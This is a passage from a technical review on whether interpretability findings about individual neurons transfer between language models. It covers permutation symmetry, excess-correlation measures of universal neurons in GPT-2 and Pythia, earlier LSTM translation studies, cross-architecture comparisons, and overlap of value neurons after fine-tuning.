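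Neurons may compare better with learned features in some model designs. Mixture-of-experts models have many more neurons but use only some of them for each token. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, neurons matched the right phrase 20 per cent of the time, far more often than in ordinary models. However, Korznikov and colleagues cite work by Guo and others (2026) in which the active units of these models remained polysemantic.

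## Whether findings hold in other models

Most descriptions of neurons come from a single trained model. Someone who retrains that model, or studies a different one, needs to know whether to expect the same neurons, similar neurons elsewhere in the network, or nothing comparable.

### Why a neuron's number means nothing in another model

Researchers identify a neuron by its layer and its position in that layer. For example, the entropy neuron that Gurnee and colleagues studied in GPT2-medium is neuron 945 in the last layer. But the position within a layer is arbitrary. Suppose we exchange neurons 1 and 2 of an MLP block by swapping the corresponding rows of W_in, entries of b_in and columns of W_out. Each neuron still has the same activation and output vector, so its contribution is the same. The block adds up these contributions, so its output doesn't depend on their order.

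Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change a model's output. Researchers call this permutation symmetry. One layer of GPT2-medium has 4,096 neurons, so it has about 10^13,020 equivalent orderings. The ordering that training produces depends on the random starting weights. In a second GPT2-medium model trained from a different seed, neuron 945 of the last layer is therefore no more likely to regulate confidence than any of the other 4,095.

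A researcher therefore has to find a neuron's counterpart in another model by its behaviour. The usual method is to run both models on the same text and look for neurons whose activations rise and fall together. This is easiest when both models split the text into the same tokens, but models from different families usually split it differently.

### Measuring whether a neuron has a counterpart

Gurnee and colleagues ran five GPT2-medium models, a to e, on 100 million tokens. The models differed only in their seeds. They correlated every neuron in model a with every neuron in each of the others, which takes almost 10 billion correlations per pair of models. For neuron i they then calculated

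excess correlation = (1/|M|) Σ_m (max_j ρ_ij − max_j ρ̄_ij)

M is the set of the other four models, and ρ_ij is the Pearson correlation between neuron i and neuron j in model m. The second term, with ρ̄, is a baseline. To calculate it, the researchers replaced each layer's neurons with random mixtures of those neurons, roughly a random rotation of the layer, and found the best match among the mixtures.

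The baseline is necessary because the best of 98,304 candidates will correlate fairly well with almost any neuron. The mixtures also carry the same information as the neurons, so a neuron that matches other neurons much better than it matches mixtures is evidence that the coordinates themselves are special. An invented neuron shows the calculation:

| Other model | Best match among neurons | Best match among mixtures | Difference |
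|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| c | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| d | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| e | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, so this one qualifies. They acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary. A neuron can also fall short of it despite having a close counterpart. If a neuron's best matches average 0.90 but its baseline is 0.45, perhaps because the neuron tracks something that affects the whole layer, its excess correlation is only 0.45.

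### How many neurons are universal

In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment with two smaller models:

| Model | MLP neurons | Universal | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | 4.16% | 1,530 |
| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1.3% | 1,250 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | 460 |

One explanation the researchers offer for the higher share in GPT2-small is that universal neurons become rarer as models grow. But size can't fully explain the difference, because Pythia-160M has exactly as many MLP neurons as GPT2-small and less than a third as many universal ones. They also note that GPT2-small has more neurons with similar weights, but they leave the question open until someone trains larger models from several seeds.

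A neuron with a counterpart in one model usually had one in all of them. For universal neurons, the correlation with the best match was on average only 0.105 higher in the model with the closest match than in the model with the weakest. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths, although the search covered every layer.

The researchers varied only the seed in order to get a rough upper limit on what to expect when more than the seed changes.

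Even when few neurons match, two models may represent the same concepts, because their polysemantic neurons can combine those concepts differently. For example, a neuron in one model might follow concept A, while the other model has one neuron that follows A + B and another that follows B. If A and B are independent and vary equally, the neuron for A has a correlation of 0.71 with the A + B neuron and 0 with the B neuron, even though subtracting the B neuron's activation from the A + B neuron's gives A exactly. If the A + B neuron instead followed the sum of ten such concepts, the correlation would fall from 0.71 to 0.32, which might be no better than the baseline.

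Gurnee and colleagues take the low rate as further evidence that neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of what a network does. The low rate is stronger evidence against reusing one model's neuron descriptions in another. Even if every model had a different set of neurons, neurons could still be a good unit for analysing each model, as the small neuron circuits in Llama suggest.

### What the universal neurons respond to

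Universal neurons have larger weights than other neurons and a strongly negative input bias, so they are inactive most of the time and occasionally very active. In other neurons, the inputs to the nonlinearity mostly follow a bell curve. The researchers had expected universal neurons to be monosemantic more often than others, and this pattern fits a neuron that responds to a single concept.

To find out what the neurons respond to, they wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token as having or lacking a property, such as containing a digit, and measures how much of the neuron's variance the label explains:

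1 − [(1 − β) × variance without the property + β × variance with it] / total variance

Here β is the share of tokens with the property. Suppose a word makes up 1 per cent of tokens. A neuron averages 4 on that word, with a variance of 1, and 0 elsewhere, with a variance of 0.01. The total variance is 0.178, and the weighted variance within the two groups is 0.020, so the word explains 89 per cent of the neuron's variance. The tests and manual inspection produced these families:

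| Family | Typical response | Where in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Alphabet (a kind of unigram neuron) | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | As above |
| Previous token | Whether the token before contained a comma, for example | Most often the fifth to seventh layers |
| Position | The token's place in the text | The first three layers |
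| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Throughout |
| Semantic | Medical abstracts, places in Japan, text not in English | Not stated |

Eighteen of the 26 letters had at least one universal alphabet neuron. The list consists mostly of properties that a program can label. A neuron for a subtle topic would probably fail every test, and Gurnee and colleagues say they left many interpretable neurons uncategorised.

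Many of the universal neurons seemed to be duplicates of others in the same model. The researchers counted 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text. They considered several explanations, including leftovers from earlier in training and groups of neurons that each estimate the same thing with independent errors. Another possibility is that the duplicates are polysemantic, and all respond to one common concept but each also responds to its own set of rarer ones. Few of the duplicates had nearly identical weights, which favours the last two explanations.

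Counterparts in different models can differ in the same way as apparent duplicates within one model. Suppose a neuron in model a has an activation of 5 on dates, which make up 1 per cent of tokens, and 1 on chess moves, which make up another 1 per cent, and is otherwise inactive. Its counterpart in model b responds identically to dates, but its weaker response is to recipes, also 1 per cent of tokens, instead of chess moves. The correlation between the two neurons is 0.96, even though half of the tokens that activate each one leave the other inactive. A universal neuron therefore shares its main response with its counterpart, but a researcher would have to check its weaker responses separately. The example also weakens the link between universal and monosemantic neurons, because two neurons can be highly correlated without either having a single meaning.

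### When universal neurons appear and whether they matter

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 Small models through training, using 5 million tokens of text. The table gives the percentage of universal neurons after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, which are a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through:

| Training steps | Threshold of 0.4 | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.6 |
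|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

Most of the universal neurons already existed a quarter of the way through training. The study has no earlier checkpoint, so it doesn't show when they first appeared. More than 80 per cent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Persistence was highest in the last two layers, at over 90 per cent, and lowest in the third to sixth. The table also shows that lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the share almost fivefold.

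The 5.71 per cent isn't directly comparable with the 4.16 per cent that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT2-small, because the two studies counted differently. Gurnee and colleagues averaged a neuron's excess correlation over all four other models before applying the threshold. Nandan and colleagues applied it to each pair of models separately, which gave four lists of universal neurons, and then averaged the percentages. The invented neuron in the worked example would count as universal in the earlier study but appear in only three of the four lists. A neuron with excess correlations of 0.70, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.40 averages 0.475, so it would fail in the earlier study but appear in one list. The later study also used a twentieth as much text and stopped before the end of training, so the two percentages don't show that neurons became less universal in the last quarter of training.

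Nandan and colleagues then set all the universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing non-universal neurons changed them very little. The effect was by far the largest for universal neurons in the first layer. Unigram neurons are concentrated there, so the effect may be larger because every later layer depends on them to identify the current token.

This comparison is less convincing than it appears. The paper describes the control as ablating all the non-universal neurons, or about 94 per cent of the MLP neurons. It's hard to believe that a model could lose that many with minimal change, so the control group was probably much smaller, but the paper does not give its size. Universal neurons also have unusually large weights, so a fairer control would ablate non-universal neurons with equally large contributions.

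### Earlier searches across translation networks

The idea that neurons shared across models matter more is older than transformer research. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) used it in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* to find the neurons they then used to control tense. They trained 18 LSTM networks on English input, three to translate into each of five languages and three to copy the English. The three networks in each group learned from different sentences. The "neurons" are the 500 units in the top layer of the part that reads the source sentence.

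They first ranked each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in any other network. A second ranking took the neuron's best correlation in each of the other networks and used the lowest of these. Suppose one neuron's best correlations in two other networks are 0.9 and 0.2, and another's are 0.7 and 0.6. The first neuron is higher in the first ranking because 0.9 is greater than 0.7, but lower in the second because 0.2 is less than 0.6. A third ranking used regression to predict a neuron from all the neurons of another network together.

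The researchers ignored the sign of the correlation, which is appropriate because reversing an LSTM unit's sign doesn't change what the network does if the weights that read it are reversed too. This isn't true of GeLU neurons, so Gurnee and colleagues looked only for positive correlations. A similar search in Llama would have to allow for both signs, because the signs of its gated neurons can be reversed in the same way as those of LSTM units.

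Erasing the top 50 neurons in an English-Spanish network lowered its BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, compared with 2 or 3 points for the bottom 50. BLEU measures how closely translations match reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Many of the top neurons tracked a word's position in the sentence, and position explained 92 per cent of one neuron's variance. The regression ranking put more neurons for particular words near the top. The researchers suggest that networks often spread information about the current word over several neurons, in which case a search for single counterparts would tend to miss it.

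Dalvi and colleagues obtained a similar result with networks that had different seeds and training data. Removing the 50 neurons with the best counterparts lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, compared with 0.5 for the bottom 50. They also ranked neurons by variance or by distance from the mean, which requires only one network. These rankings shared less than a tenth of their top 50 neurons with the cross-model ranking, and removing their top neurons did less damage. This control, which the GPT-2 ablation lacks, shows that large fluctuations alone don't explain why shared neurons matter.

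Bau and colleagues also followed one neuron across tasks. In an English-Arabic network, it was positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones, including irregular verbs such as "held". These are the correlations with its closest counterparts in the other networks:

| Target language | Correlations |
|---|---|
| Arabic (the two other networks) | 0.66, 0.57 |
| French | −0.69, −0.58, −0.48 |
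| Spanish | 0.56, 0.36, 0.22 |
| Russian | −0.50, −0.39, −0.29 |
| Chinese | −0.51, −0.30, −0.18 |
| English (copying) | −0.33, −0.19, −0.03 |

The correlations are weakest where the task least requires tense. A network that copies English never has to choose a verb form, and Chinese verbs don't mark tense. The closest counterpart was in a French network, so changing the target language didn't by itself prevent a close match. But the three Spanish networks differ widely even though they share a target language. The study also had no rotated baseline. Even the correlation of 0.69 would meet the GPT-2 criterion only if the baseline were below 0.19.

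Neurons that detect text inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets recurred more reliably. In 13 of the 15 translation networks, the best neuron at this task had an F1 score between 0.54 and 0.76, and the second-best usually scored much lower. Karpathy and colleagues had found similar units in LSTMs that predict characters.

### Different architectures

Most comparisons between architectures use coordinates of each layer's output instead of MLP neurons. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) compared versions of BERT, GPT, GPT2, XLNet and ELMo in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*. XLNet is a transformer trained to predict words in varying orders, and the original ELMo is a recurrent network. Because the models split text into different tokens, the researchers represented each word by the vector for its last token.

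They measured similarity in several ways. One measure matched each coordinate in a layer with its closest counterpart in another layer. Another used regression to predict each coordinate from all the coordinates in the other layer, and a third compared whole layers. In the example with concepts A and B, the first measure would give the neuron for A a score of 0.71, but regression would predict that neuron perfectly.

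Individual neurons were similar across layers of the same model but very different across models. Comparing whole layers showed considerable similarity between models, and regression showed the most. Wu and colleagues conclude that different architectures may have similar representations but different individual neurons.

Part of this result follows from how transformers work. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so coordinate 300 after one layer largely repeats coordinate 300 after the layer before. The residual stream has no privileged basis by design, so nothing keeps its coordinates aligned between models. We should therefore expect low similarity between models here, and we can infer little from it about the hidden layer, where the nonlinearity could lead separately trained models to converge. Regression also has an advantage, because a combination of hundreds of coordinates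 can always fit at least as well as the best single one.

Models in the same family were the most alike. Wu and colleagues point out that these models usually share both training data and architecture, so either could be the reason. But even untrained models with random weights were more alike within a family than between families, so some of the similarity comes from the architecture.

Architectures also differ in how many coordinates they use for a property. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) found that XLNet concentrates linguistic properties in separate groups of neurons, while BERT and others spread each property over more neurons, with more overlap between properties. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues needed over three times as many coordinates for a grammatical attribute in BERT as in fastText. Such a count therefore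 applies only to the model and method used to obtain it.

Some contrasts held across the models Durrani and colleagues studied. Properties of word form, such as tense endings, needed fewer neurons than syntax did.

### Models fine-tuned from the same base

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new data. Unlike training a new model, it starts from the base model's weights, so neurons and coordinates keep their places unless the further training moves information between them. It therefore makes sense to ask whether neuron 945 still does the same thing after fine-tuning.

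Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, tested this with what they call value neurons. These are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons, that help to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. The researchers trained a small two-layer network to make this prediction from one layer's output, then ranked the coordinates by the size of the weights the network gave them. They compared Qwen-2.5-7B with two models that other teams had made from it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The table gives the intersection over union of the selected coordinates, averaged over layers 2 to 4:

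| Share of coordinates selected | Expected by chance | Base and SimpleRL-Zoo | Base and PPO-Zero | The two tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.723 | 0.705 | 0.676 |
| 10% | 0.053 | 0.429 | 0.408 | 0.362 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.283 | 0.290 | 0.236 |

The top 1 per cent is about 36 of the 3,584 coordinates. An intersection over union of 0.283 means that the base model and the first tuned model share about 16 of them, where chance would give fewer than one. The tuned models share fewer with each other than with the base model, as we would expect if each had changed separately.

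More than half of the top coordinates still changed, and it's unclear how much of this was due to fine-tuning. Two predictors trained on different answers from the same model might also select somewhat different coordinates. Xu and colleagues list this instability as a possible confound, and without measuring it we don't know how much overlap to expect from an unchanged model. They also mention the very large values of some selected coordinates as a possible confound. If a predictor favours such coordinates, the overlap may partly show that fine-tuning preserves large values.

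The choice of layers probably also increased the overlap. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning affects higher layers more than lower ones, and layers 2 to 4 are near the bottom of a 28-layer model. The overlap may be smaller near the output.

Xu and colleagues also report value neurons in Llama and Phi models, but they did not match coordinates between the model families, where coordinate numbers have no shared meaning. Instead, they found that the predictor in each model remained about as accurate when limited to a few coordinates. This result is weaker than a match would be, because many different small sets of coordinates may carry the same signal.

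### Neurons, types of neuron and patterns across layers

A finding about a single neuron, such as "Neuron 945 in the last layer regulates confidence", carries over to the same-numbered neuron only in models descended from the same weights. Among models that differ only in their random seed, a search by correlation finds a close counterpart for roughly one neuron in 20 to one in 80, depending on the model and the criterion.

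Claims about a type of neuron, such as "language models have neurons that regulate confidence", have held up better. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in four other model families, and researchers have found position neurons in OPT, GPT2 and the translation LSTMs. But such claims are also easier to satisfy, because someone who searches 100,000 neurons for any that loosely fit a type is likely to find a few, even if the type plays no particular role in the model. The evidence is better when the same test, with a threshold chosen in advance, finds many more matches among a trained model's neurons than among random directions.

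Patterns across layers allow more specific predictions about a new model. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that promote words give way to neurons that suppress them near the output. They saw this shift in all five seeds of GPT2-medium and largely again in Pythia models. The critical units that Qin and colleagues identified in 21 models were concentrated in the outer layers. These comparisons don't require matching individual neurons, so different tokens are less of an obstacle.

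Patterns across layers can depend on details of the architecture. Unlike the other OPT models, the 350-million-parameter version has no dead neurons, and it normalises its activations at a different point. In GPT-2, neurons with opposite input and output weights are mainly in early layers. Gerstner and Schütze found that depletion neurons, the nearest equivalent in gated models, are more typical of the last layers.

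The direct evidence on matching neurons comes from small models, partly because the search takes so much computation. Gurnee and colleagues propose comparing only layers of similar depth, where they found most of the matches. In a 24-layer model, comparing each layer with its counterpart and that layer's immediate neighbours would require about an eighth as many correlations. Researchers would still have to train the same large model several times from different seeds, which takes more computation than the search.
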